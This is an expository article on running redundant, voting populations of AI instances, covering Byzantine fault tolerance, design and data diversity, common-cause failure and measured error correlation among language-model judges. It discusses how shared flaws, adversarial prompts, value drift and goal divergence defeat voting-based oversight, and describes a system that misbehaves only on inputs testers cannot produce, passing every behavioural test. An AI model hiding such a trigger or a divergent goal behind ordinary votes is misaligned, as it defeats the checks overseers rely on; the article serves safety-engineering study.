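# Deliberate design diversity or uniformity in redundant populations of AI systems

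## Why run many copies of an AI, and why vary them

A redundant population of AI systems is a group that does the same work in parallel, so that when one system goes wrong the others can outvote it. Suppose seven such systems judge an operator's high-stakes request to let maintenance software change a live computer network, which it can so far only read. Each system receives the same evidence and policy, works through them on its own, and answers yes or no. A counter then carries out the answer that has at least four votes. If one system misreads the policy, the other six still decide correctly and the mistake does no harm.

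Each running system in a redundant population is an instance, with its own inputs and history. Instances start from a master version, a stored and protected design, and an operator can reset them to it. A population is uniform when all its instances come from one master version. Uniformity is cheaper because copying a trained system costs far less than training another.

How much voting reduces errors depends on whether the instances err independently. Suppose each is wrong in one case out of ten. If their errors are independent, four or more of the seven are wrong together in about 0.27% of cases, so voting cuts the error rate more than thirtyfold. If all seven err on the same cases, the vote is wrong in one case out of ten, the same as a single instance. He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, describe a request for write access that goes wrong through shared error. Several AI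 validators read the same request, follow the voting protocol, sign correctly and answer in time, but a quorum approves the request and the change crosses the boundary that isolates the control system.

A designer can make the instances differ in the hope that they will make different mistakes. But instances built differently may also have different goals, and a population with several goals has problems that a uniform one does not.

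### Voting and shared faults

Engineers used voting to make computers reliable long before they applied it to AI. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease wrote that the only way they knew to build a reliable computer, other than using intrinsically reliable components, was to have several processors compute the same result and take the majority. The Space Shuttle ran four redundant flight computers in step and voted off any that disagreed, with a fifth, independent computer as a backup. In *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025), deVadoss and Artzt take the Shuttle as a precedent for AI.

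Running several copies works well against physical faults, because chips burn out at different times. Schneider (1990) explains in *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* that physical and electrical isolation keeps one processor's failure from bringing down the next. Isolation does not protect against design mistakes. Salako and Strigini (2013) point out in *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?* that identical copies contain identical design faults, so whatever makes one copy fail tends to make the others fail too. The wrong results then agree, so they look plausible and are hard to recognise as failures. Engineers call the failure of several parts at once from one shared cause a common-mode failure.

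The usual defence is design diversity, which means deliberately building redundant parts in different ways to do the same task. Powell, Arlat and colleagues (2011), in *Tolerance of Design Faults*, trace the idea to Dionysius Lardner's nineteenth-century account of Charles Babbage's mechanical computers. Its modern form dates from the 1970s. In 1977 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis introduced N-version programming, in which separate teams write N programs from one specification, a computer runs all of them, and a voter picks the majority output. The recovery block, from the same decade, runs one program and turns to an alternative only when the result fails an acceptance test. That test must recognise a bad answer by itself, whereas N-version programming only needs to compare answers. Nobody has a ready-made test of correctness for a judgment like the one about write access, so comparison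 is often the only option.

Separately written programs can still fail on the same inputs. Salako and Strigini recount the best-known experiment on this, by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which pairs of versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, though far less often than the average single version failed. Design diversity is therefore different from failure diversity, which is the degree to which instances fail on different inputs. A designer can determine failure diversity only by measuring it.

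### How many faults seven instances can survive

Proposals for redundant AI often borrow an exact result about voting groups from distributed computing. It concerns the worst kind of fault, in which a member behaves arbitrarily and may send contradictory reports to different members or collude with other faulty ones. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) showed that three processors cannot tolerate one such faulty member, although engineers had generally assumed they could.

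The later paper by Lamport and colleagues explains why with a story about generals outside an enemy city, which gave the "Byzantine fault" its name. A commander sends an order to two lieutenants, who then tell each other what they heard. In one situation, the commander is loyal and orders both to attack, but the second lieutenant is a traitor and tells the first that the order was to retreat. The first lieutenant must attack, because a loyal commander ordered it. In another situation, the commander is the traitor. He orders the first lieutenant to attack and the second to retreat, and the second honestly reports "retreat". The first lieutenant has received the same messages as before, so he attacks again. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant obeys his own order and retreats, so the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

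The impossibility result for three generals extends to larger groups. If some method let 3f members tolerate f traitors, three generals could each simulate a third of the members and so tolerate one traitor, which is impossible. A group therefore needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f arbitrarily faulty ones, and seven members can tolerate two.

Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, reach the same number by counting replies on a network that may delay messages. A group of n members, up to f of them faulty, cannot wait for more than n − f replies, because the faulty members may never answer. But the missing replies may belong to honest members that are slow, so f of the replies received could be from faulty members. The other n − 2f replies must outnumber these, so n must exceed 3f. With seven members and two faults, the group acts on five replies, at least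 three of them honest. With six members, it would act on four replies, and two of those could be faulty, leaving no honest majority.

The bound applies to members that must reach agreement among themselves. Schneider shows that 2f + 1 members are enough when all of them are guaranteed to receive the same requests and something outside the group takes the majority of their outputs. The seven instances in the opening example, which have a trusted counter, could therefore survive three arbitrary faults. Pease and colleagues found that 2f + 1 processors are also enough if they sign their messages. Castro and Liskov use signatures and still need 3f + 1, because on their network nobody can tell a slow member from a crashed one.

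These figures limit how many members may fail, but the designer must separately address how likely members are to fail together. Schneider states that the number of tolerable faults is unrelated to the reliability of the components, and his construction assumes that each failure affects at most one processor. Castro and Liskov also assume independent failures. To make this assumption plausible under attack, they recommend that each machine run different code and a different operating system, with its own administrator and password, and they name N-version programming as one way to get different code. In a uniform population of AI instances, a single design fault breaks this assumption. If all seven members misread the policy in the same way, all seven are faulty, but the bound allows only two.

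He and Yu count members that follow the protocol but make the same mistake, as well as members that are faulty. Let q be the number of approvals an action needs and f the number of arbitrarily faulty members. Let e be the largest number of other members that follow the protocol but will approve the same invalid action; an operator can estimate e only to some stated level of confidence. The invalid action cannot pass while f + e is smaller than q. With seven members, two arbitrary faults and a threshold of five, this condition holds only if e is at most two. If the five remaining members are copies that share a blind spot, e is five. Raising the threshold to six would not solve the problem, because the two faulty members could then block every valid action by withholding their votes.

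Copies of a language model can be far from independent. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), where models stand in for human voters, Anthropic's Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and Meta's Llama did so for 84 to 90%. Five runs represented the worst-served group no more accurately than one run, within statistical error. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) switched the reasoning mode of two models on and off without changing their weights. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. Reasoning also made wrong answers rarer, so voting did not become worse overall, but the remaining errors were harder to outvote.

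### Why a long-lived order needs both reliability and one goal

A wrong majority does the most damage where nothing outside the population can correct it. Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) describes the extreme case. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. A singleton could solve coordination problems, such as arms races, that defeat a world of independent powers, but it would also remove the checks those powers place on one another. When one state among many adopts a ruinous economic system, rivals overtake it, some of its people leave, and better ideas arrive from abroad. A singleton that made the same mistake would have no rivals, and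 there would be no other country for people to move to or ideas to come from. If AI instances made its decisions, their errors could be discovered only within the population.

Such an order might also last a very long time. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that human-level AI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue a chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Digital error correction can keep a description of the goal intact almost indefinitely. It is harder to prevent value drift, a change in an instance's goals caused by what it learns or experiences. Error correction does not stop value drift, because the goals can change even when the machine processes its data correctly. An instance that never learned anything would not drift, but it could not act competently in a changing world. One of the paper's remedies is a majority vote among instances with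 slightly different backgrounds, which would cancel drift in random directions.

That remedy, like every use of voting to mask faults, assumes that the instances began with the same goal. Schneider counts a component as faulty once its behaviour departs from its specification, so identifying a fault requires a standard shared by the whole group. Suppose four of the seven instances aim at one outcome and three at another. Their vote then settles a conflict rather than masking an error, and replacing a single instance can reverse the policy. On a larger scale, *AGI and Lock-in* similarly warns that if different parts of an institution each maintain their own values, those values may diverge slightly and lead to conflicts worse than the original disagreement.

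The demand for one goal applies only to the instances whose votes are supposed to check one another, not to everyone living under a singleton. Bostrom notes that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain a great variety of agents with very different goals, as a liberal democracy does.

The case for varying redundant copies is that a fault in one design may be absent from another. deVadoss and Artzt therefore recommend AI modules with different algorithms, architectures, hardware and training data, ideally from several vendors. But for He and Yu, adding nominally different agents helps only if it measurably reduces the risk that many of them endorse the same wrong action.

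The case against variation is that instances with different designs may aim at different outcomes (goal divergence), and that inherited differences give selection something to act on. Selection occurs when operators, or the instances themselves, copy instances with some inherited trait more than others, changing the population's make-up. Bostrom lists the power to steer evolution away from bad outcomes as an advantage of a singleton, but a singleton that varied its own instances carelessly could start evolution toward such outcomes among them. He also allows that a superintelligent singleton might use evolutionary methods to increase its internal diversity if that served its goals. Uniformity guarantees only that the instances share a goal. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger has argued that AI systems built alike are likely to be aligned together or misaligned together.

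### Variation in inputs, in design and in goals

Much of the disagreement about diversity comes from running together three things that can vary.

Instances with the same design can be given different inputs. Software engineers call this data diversity, which Ammann and Knight proposed in *Data Diversity* as an approach to software fault tolerance. Powell and colleagues explain that the faults that survive testing are often subtle and triggered only by rare input values, so a slight, acceptable change to the input may avoid them. Running identical copies on slightly different data also costs less than building separate designs. An AI population could do the same by giving each instance a different summary of the case, or the same arguments in a different order. The voter must then compare verdicts rather than expect outputs to match exactly, since Lamport and colleagues could guarantee identical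 outputs only for identical inputs. Changing the inputs exposes judgments that depend on the wording, but it does not help with a mistaken belief that every copy holds however the question is put.

Variation in design goes further and changes the training, data, architecture or code. The amount of variation can differ widely. At the low end of the examples deVadoss and Artzt give, one neural network is trained several times from different starting values. At the high end, a neural network, a decision tree and a hand-written set of rules all do the same job.

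Instances vary in their goals when they aim at different outcomes, and an observer can easily mistake this for a difference of opinion. Two instances may disagree about whether the request for write access violates the policy while both aim to uphold it. Voting is meant for that kind of disagreement. If one of them would rather see the policy weakened, its vote may look the same, and the count will not reveal the difference in goals.

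A designer could vary the code of the programs Chen and Avizienis considered without varying the goal, because the goal was in the specification and the programs had none of their own. This may be harder with trained AI systems. *AGI and Lock-in* observes that people seem to hold their values as a spread-out mixture of heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought. If AI systems do the same, a change in training that alters an instance's mistakes may also alter its goals. If a system's goal is instead separate from the rest of its cognition, for example as an explicit function that it maximises, designers could hold the goal fixed and vary everything else. Even differences in input can become differences in goals when an instance keeps what it learns, unless an operator resets it to its master version before the differences build up.

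## Sorting the faults that identical copies can and cannot outvote

Identical copies can outvote a fault only if it leaves most of them right in a given case, so a designer has to ask how each fault reaches the copies. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen attribute a shared failure to a root cause, which is the most basic reason that a part fails, and a coupling factor, which exposes several parts to that cause. Coupling factors include having the same design, software, operating staff or location. Copies of one master version have the same design and software, so a root cause in either reaches all of them. Other root causes reach several copies only through another coupling factor, such as being run in the same building.

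### Faults that usually strike one copy

Hardware errors are the easiest faults to outvote. Radiation may flip a bit in one machine's memory and spoil that instance's answer, while the other instances still answer correctly. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman note that the chance of random local damage changing the majority falls exponentially with the number of copies. To protect a long computation, an engineer can break it into parts, run each part on several machines and pass on the most common result. A computation of w operations then needs work in proportion to w log w, which is manageable even when w is huge. These methods assume that errors are independent. The three authors think this assumption is reasonable for small hardware faults but not for a meteor that hits the computer. Errors may also be correlated among instances in one data centre, because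 they share its power supply and cooling.

Random sampling also makes copies err independently. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and operators usually set it to choose partly at random. Two copies can therefore answer the same question differently, and a vote discards the occasional odd answer. But the copies draw from the same probabilities, which limits how much a vote can achieve.

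Instances with separate histories can drift separately. One that has spent months on a single job may pick up habits that the others lack, and the others can outvote it. But if the operator sends every instance the same update, or the same persuasive argument reaches them all, they may drift together. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that an institution with something important to teach many copies should first teach a few and test whether their goals have changed.

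### Faults that usually strike every copy

When one copy misreads an instruction, the others tend to misread it too, because they all interpret the text in the same way. Separate designs can share this problem. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) traced many coincident failures among 48 agent-written programs to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

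Every copy inherits the master version's training flaws, such as a gap in the data or a false belief. Comparing a copy with the master doesn't reveal these flaws, because the two match exactly. A flaw can also stay hidden for years if the inputs that trigger it are rare.

If an attacker can alter only what one instance reads, the others outvote it. But if the hostile text is in the maintenance request itself, all seven instances read it, and whatever deceives one will probably deceive the rest. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that a single adversarial prompt can make every agent built on one model fail at once. Error rates from ordinary cases don't predict this risk well, because an attacker searches for an input that works and can reuse it.

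The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, failed because two identical units had the same design fault. The units were inertial reference systems, which measured the rocket's orientation and movement. One was active, and the other ran alongside it as a backup that the main computer could switch to. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the loss to software taken almost unchanged from Ariane 4. The software converted a 64-bit number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, and the number became too large to fit. The backup unit shut down because of the error, and the active unit did the same in the next 72-millisecond data cycle. With no working unit to switch to, the main computer treated diagnostic output from the active unit as flight data and swung the engine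 nozzles to their limits, and the rocket broke up.

More identical copies of Ariane 501's two inertial reference units would have shut down too. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, both units were still physically healthy. Their specification required a shutdown after any software exception because the Ariane programme's culture was to address only random hardware failures, which a backup handles well. The calculation that failed served no purpose after lift-off. Engineers had left its number conversion unprotected, partly to limit the processor's workload, and because they wrongly believed the number could not grow too large to convert. The board concluded that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the fault.

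### A small share of common failures limits the vote

Most populations face both kinds of fault, and a small proportion of shared failures can account for most wrong votes. Suppose five copies are each wrong in 5% of cases. If they fail independently, the chance that at least three are wrong together is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012.

The five copies therefore give a wrong majority in about 0.12% of cases, which is more than forty times better than one copy.

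The beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, adds shared failures to this calculation. It divides a part's failure rate into independent and common portions, and the beta factor is the common portion's share of the total. With a beta factor of 0.1, a tenth of each copy's failures affect all the copies at once. These shared failures make the vote wrong in 0.5% of cases, and independent failures add a little under 0.1%, for a total of about 0.6%.

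| Number of copies | Wrong majority, all failures independent | Wrong majority, one tenth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.73% | 1.09% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 0.59% |
| 7 | 0.019% | 0.51% |
| 11 | 0.0006% | 0.50% |

However many copies the operator adds, the last column cannot fall below 0.5%, which is the beta factor multiplied by the error rate of one copy. Rausand and Lundteigen show the same limit for safety equipment by comparing a system that needs one working device out of two and a system that needs two out of three. The formulas for the two systems have different terms for independent failures but the same term for common-cause failures.

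Money for extra copies is therefore often better spent elsewhere. With five copies, halving the beta factor lowers the rate of wrong majorities to about 0.35%, a level that no number of extra copies could reach at the original beta factor. Halving the master version's error rate instead, with the beta factor unchanged, lowers it to about 0.26%. Design diversity is meant to reduce the beta factor, whereas better training and testing are meant to reduce the error rate, which lowers both independent and shared failures.

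The beta factor is a share of failures. It differs from the co-failure rate, which is the share of all cases in which every instance is wrong (about 0.5% in this example).

Engineers set the beta factor by expert judgment, by checklist or from operating records. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for functional safety, gives values between 0.5% and 10%, depending on the equipment and on measures such as separation and diversity. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of its questions are ambiguous and its scores unexplained. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the approach to software in digital control systems. The standard's low figures are unsuitable for copies of an AI, because when a fixed program contains a design fault and every copy receives the same input, the beta factor for that fault is 1.

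The beta-factor model also assumes that a common cause always makes every part fail. Kelly and Hemphill, who compared several ways of estimating common failures on simulated data, found the model conservative. This simplification matters for language models because a flaw in one may only make a wrong answer likely. If each copy has a 70% chance of giving the same wrong answer to a question, a few copies may well answer correctly, but the majority will still be wrong 84% of the time with five copies and 92% of the time with eleven. Voting therefore brings the outcome closer to the total failure that the beta-factor model assumes.

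### Repeated sampling settles on the most frequent answer

The same arithmetic explains why asking one model many times improves its accuracy so little. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 60% of the time and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer. A majority of five copies is right 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 copies 98% of the time. On a second question the proportions are reversed, so a single copy is right 40% of the time, a majority of five 32%, and a majority of 101 only 2%. If the two kinds of question are equally common, a single copy and a majority of any size are both right half the time overall.

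*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) states that, for any fixed question, repeated answers from one model are independent draws from one distribution. As the number of draws grows, the vote converges on the most frequent answer in that distribution. The accuracy of a very large team is therefore the share of questions on which that answer is correct.

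In tests of 13 open-weight models, increasing the team from two copies to 30 raised the accuracy of the vote by 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points on five sets of mathematics, science and knowledge questions. The right answer was often present but outvoted. On grade-school mathematics, at least one of 30 copies was right on 54% of problems, while a single copy was right on 34%. The convergence rule predicted the accuracy of the vote to within half a percentage point on average.

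Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the sampling temperature of one model so that unlikely outputs became more common. This made it more likely that at least one copy was right, but the accuracy of the vote did not change because the extra variety was spread over wrong answers.

Averaging numerical estimates had the same problem. The researchers asked ten of the models for rough estimates of unknown quantities, a task human crowds can do well because individual errors cancel. Errors that all samples of a model shared on a given question made up about 87% of the squared error, measured on a logarithmic scale, so averaging even an infinite number of copies could have removed only the remaining 13%.

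These experiments probably understate how much voting can help current systems, because the largest model had 20 billion parameters and most of the models had to answer before they reasoned. The two models that reasoned first gained 7.2 and 2.8 points when the team grew from one copy to 30, while the others changed by a point or less. Althoubi found that reasoning makes wrong answers more likely to match, which is compatible with these gains because reasoning can also make the right answer the most frequent one on more questions. The convergence rule holds either way, because it depends only on the copies drawing from the same distribution.

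### Changing the input and keeping the program

Data diversity gives identical copies different inputs, which changes that distribution without a second design. A fault's failure region, as Ammann and Knight call it, is the set of inputs on which the fault causes failure. Data diversity works when a small change to an input moves it out of that region.

Ammann and Knight use the term re-expression for a change to a program's input that preserves the information the program needs. Sensor readings, for example, are accurate only within some tolerance, so an engineer can replace a reading with any other value within that tolerance. If a program uses only the relative positions of a set of points, the engineer can shift or rotate the whole set. In N-copy programming, several copies of the program run in parallel on differently re-expressed inputs, and a voter compares their outputs. A retry block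 works like a recovery block, except that after a failed acceptance test the same program runs again on re-expressed data.

Ammann and Knight's pilot study, reported in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987), used seven known faults from the Knight and Leveson programs. These programs processed radar points with coordinates between −40 and 40. Ammann and Knight moved each point a short distance in a random direction and estimated how many failures a retry block with a perfect acceptance test would prevent. For four faults, moving the points by only 0.001 eliminated all the failures. For two others, 80% and 97% of the failures remained after three retries at a distance of 0.001, but only 3% and 7% remained at 0.1. For the last fault, 75% of the failures remained even at 0.1.

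The difference came from the size of the failure regions. Ammann and Knight mapped the region of the most persistent fault with grid points 0.2 apart, but they needed points a millionth apart for one of the faults that disappeared. Every input they tried inside either region made the program fail.

With re-expressed inputs, a retry block succeeds if any one attempt escapes the failure region and the acceptance test can recognise the good result, but a vote succeeds only if most of the copies escape. If each re-expressed input is still more likely than not to trigger the same wrong output, adding copies makes a wrong majority more likely. Re-expression would probably not have saved Ariane 5, because the number that overflowed was rising with the rocket's speed and a slightly lower reading would only have delayed the error.

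An AI model that misreads one ambiguous phrase has a narrow failure region, so rewording the request can avoid the error. Rewording doesn't help when the model has a false belief about who may approve write access, because that failure region is wide enough to include every wording of the request.

Re-expression can reveal an error even when it cannot produce a correct majority. Knight, Ammann and Santos, in *The Effectiveness of Data Diversity As An Error Detection*, treat unexpected differences between the outputs as a sign of error. An operator could do the same with AI copies and refer a request to a person whenever rewording it splits the vote.

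### How far resetting and voting reach

*AGI and Lock-in* proposes keeping an institution's goal stable by combining resets, varied inputs and voting. For a novel or high-stakes decision, the institution starts many copies of the original AI system in their original state, so that none has had time to drift. Each copy receives a different summary of the situation, with the evidence and arguments in a different order. The copies discuss the decision with one another and can advise on what summaries further copies should receive. The scheme also uses a majority vote to guard against random drift. For routine work, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recommend frequent resets and having "very similar systems" perform exactly the same task, in case one drifts by chance.

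A footnote to that last recommendation limits the gain to uncorrelated errors and excludes cases with a huge number of possible options, where voting fails. Seven copies that each write a plan for repairing a network will probably produce seven different plans, none with a majority. Instead, one copy could write the plan and the others could vote on whether to approve it. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes something similar for research, where copies that have spent much less time on a topic must approve each new insight or design.

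The scheme handles faults that affect only one copy well, within the footnote's limit. Resetting erases what an instance has accumulated from its own history, and the vote masks hardware errors and unlucky samples. The different summaries are a less exact tool than Ammann and Knight's re-expression because summaries omit information. Two copies may disagree only because one copy's summary lacked a fact that the other's included.

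The scheme's discussion stage may add less than its vote. Fortuna and Bertalanič let copies read one another's answers and revise their own over two more rounds. On grade-school mathematics, this raised accuracy by 26.5 points when a copy had one peer and by 26.6 points when it had 29. Much of the gain probably came from the chance to reason before giving a final answer, which does not require a group. With six of the 13 models, teams of 30 did significantly worse after discussion than teams of five, and with three they did better. The researchers suggest that copies can adopt a wrong intermediate result once several peers share it. An institution that wants independent judgments should therefore record the votes before discussion.

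Drift in a common direction is harder to catch. If a new argument changes the goals of every copy that hears it, the informed copies will all vote the same way and the majority will confirm the change. Finnveden and his co-authors describe a separate check, in which less-informed copies question the informed ones and raise an alarm if the informed copies have abandoned a rule that the original system treated as unbreakable. This check works because the copies know different things, but a less-informed copy may object only because it lacks a relevant fact.

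Neither resetting nor voting removes a flaw in the master version. A reset restores the flaw. When copies disagree irreconcilably, *AGI and Lock-in* advises the institution to choose a safe option, even if it is not the best one, and to keep the troublesome input away from its systems. But copies that share a flaw may all agree, and then nothing prompts the institution to be cautious. Less-informed copies may also share the flaw because they come from the same master version.

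The institution then has to find the flaw by testing the master version and inspecting its internal computations. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that testers cannot produce every input. The factors of a sufficiently large number, for instance, are very hard to find but easy to check. A system that misbehaved only when it was given such factors could pass every behavioural test, and all its copies would misbehave on the same input. The three authors propose supervising a system whenever it receives an input that testers could not have produced. If the supervisor is another copy of the same master version, it may fail on that input too.

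## Measuring how often instances fail together

A supervisor built separately from the system it watches may still share that system's flaws. A designer who uses several designs therefore needs to know how often they fail on the same inputs. Reliability engineers explained in the 1980s why teams that never communicate produce programs that fail together, and researchers have since measured shared failures in panels of language models.

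### Why separately built versions fail together

Programs written for the same task are much more likely to fail on some inputs than on others. Eckhardt and Lee built a probability model from this observation in 1985, which Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity*. The model treats writing a program as a random draw from all the programs that a development process might produce, and θ(x) is the probability that a program drawn this way fails on input x.

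If two teams work separately, both of their programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². The probability that both fail on a randomly chosen input is the average of θ(x)² over all inputs, weighted by how often each input occurs:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

Here E[θ] is the failure rate of an average program, so E[θ]² is the joint failure rate under independence. The variance Var(θ) measures how much difficulty varies from input to input. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Uneven difficulty therefore makes programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even when the teams share only the task.

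Suppose θ is 0.01 on 90% of inputs and 0.3 on the other 10%. An average program fails on 3.9% of inputs. Two programs fail together with probability

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.3² ≈ 0.0091,

whereas independence would give 0.039² ≈ 0.0015. The reason for the sixfold difference is that one program's failure is evidence that the input is hard. Once one program has failed, the chance that the input belongs to the hard tenth rises from 10% to 77%, and the chance that the other program fails rises from 3.9% to 23%. A majority vote of three programs is wrong on 2.2% of inputs, compared with 0.44% under independence.

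The formula also covers copies of one AI model that differ only through random sampling. Here θ(x) is the probability that the model answers x wrongly. This probability is often close to 0 or 1, so the variance is large and the copies fail together. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports error correlations for 15 models that estimated unknown quantities. On one set of questions, the correlation was 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models.

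The same work found a kind of dependence that the Eckhardt-Lee model leaves out. Some models' runs used different versions of the prompt, and the wording affected all the answers in a run. For one model, this produced correlations of up to 0.65 even after the researchers subtracted the model's average error on each question. Anything that several instances share besides the question, such as a prompt or a body of training text, can raise joint failure above the Eckhardt-Lee figure.

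Different versions can still be worth having. In the Knight and Leveson experiment, 27 versions ran on a million test cases. Littlewood and colleagues report that voting groups of three were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, although some groups were considerably less reliable than some single versions. The Eckhardt-Lee formula likewise describes an average over all the programs that teams might have written, so it cannot be used to predict how reliable one particular pair is.

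### Methods with different weak points

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every version comes from the same development process. In 1989 Littlewood and Miller extended the model to two methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the inputs that are hard for method A also tend to be hard for method B. If they tend to be easy for method B, the covariance is negative and the two versions fail together less often than independent ones would.

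Suppose both methods have the failure rates of the earlier example, but their hard tenths do not overlap. On 20% of inputs, one version fails with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.01. On the remaining 80%, both have a failure probability of 0.01. Joint failure is then

0.2 × 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.01² ≈ 0.0007,

which is less than half the figure for independence and about a thirteenth of the figure for two versions made by the same method.

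Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. The one negative example they cite comes from a rather contrived experiment in which researchers planted the errors. Without negative covariance, mixing methods still usually reduces joint failure, though by less, if the methods are equally reliable and differ in which inputs are hard for them. But if method B is much less reliable than method A, a mixed pair can be worse than two versions made by method A.

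These results concern systems that work as long as either version works, such as a reactor protection system in which each of two computers can order a shutdown. A system that takes a majority vote can fail more often with diverse versions than with identical ones. Suppose three programs each fail on 10% of inputs. If they are identical, the vote also fails on 10%. If they differ, and each of the three pairs fails together on a separate 5% of inputs, each program still fails on 10% and no input makes all three fail, but the vote fails on 15%.

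### The effective number of votes

An evaluator can measure dependence in a real population by giving every instance the same questions and recording each answer as right or wrong. The correlation between two instances' records, φ, is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they fail on exactly the same questions.

Suppose there are k instances with the same error rate and the same φ between every pair. If σ² is the variance of one instance's errors, the share of instances that are wrong on a question has variance σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. For n independent instances, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

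n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The statistician Leslie Kish developed this formula for survey sampling. As k grows, n approaches 1/φ, so correlation caps the effective number of votes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The average φ was 0.39, so the nine judges had 2.18 effective votes, and adding more judges at the same average φ could not raise that above about 2.6. Five judges had 1.96. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors had been independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time.

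The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. A majority vote of simulated independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right on about 94%. On two other collections of sentence-judgment questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. However, an operator needs an answer key to identify that judge.

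Kohli also tested whether difficulty explained the shortfall, by letting the simulated judges make more errors on items where people disagreed more. With three levels of difficulty, this explained only 7% of the shortfall. The result is compatible with the Eckhardt-Lee model, because θ measures how hard items are for the models, and people's disagreements may be a poor guide to that.

More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed little of the gap between the panel and the simulated independent judges. Weighting each judge by its accuracy raised the panel's score from 72.0% to 72.2%. The Dawid-Skene method, which infers each judge's typical mistakes from the votes alone, lowered it to 70.7%. Across four collections of questions, neither method closed more than 11% of the gap. A method that also accounted for the correlations between judges closed 21% on one collection but did worse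 than a plain majority vote on another. When most judges make the same mistake, their votes look much like the votes of judges who are right.

By the same formula, human panels had 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on Kohli's three collections of sentence-judgment questions, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. This comparison favours people because Kohli simulated the human panels of ten by sampling from the pooled human answers, and used the majority answer in that pool as the correct one.

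*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) also compared models with people, using 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. The errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77, which corresponds to about 1.2 effective votes. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which creates some correlation by itself. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, so 0.77 overstates how much the models shared mistaken beliefs.

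Larger panels and newer models have not removed the problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes among 32 judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors (φ) was 0.56, so the three judges provided only 1.4 effective votes. They erred together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

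### What the effective number of votes does not predict

A panel with few effective votes can still be accurate. The three judges that Hossain and colleagues tested reached 93.3% accuracy by majority vote. A mixed panel of 11 judges, which included weaker models, had 3.8 effective votes but reached only 91.5%. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 judge configurations had about 2.6 effective votes but still outperformed every member.

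The formula describes how much the share of wrong instances varies, but a majority vote is wrong only when that share exceeds one half. In the first example, where θ is 0.3 on the hard inputs, φ is 0.20, so adding versions can never give more than about five effective votes. But most versions are right even on the hard inputs, so a vote among enough of them would almost never be wrong.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, use a model that accounts for this. In their model, each agent has a hidden score for each case, and it errs when the score crosses a cutoff. One part of the score is common to all agents, and the rest is the agent's own. On some cases the common part is bad enough to mislead most agents, so a majority of any size errs. If p is the accuracy of one agent, ρ is the correlation between two agents' hidden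 scores and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the error rate of an unlimited majority is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ).

Li and Hai estimated an average ρ of about 0.6 for pairs of open-weight models from different families. Under their model, at that ρ, a majority vote among agents that are each right 80% of the time would still be wrong in about 14% of cases, however many agents voted. Repeated samples from a single model had a median ρ of 1.00, so voting among them gained almost nothing.

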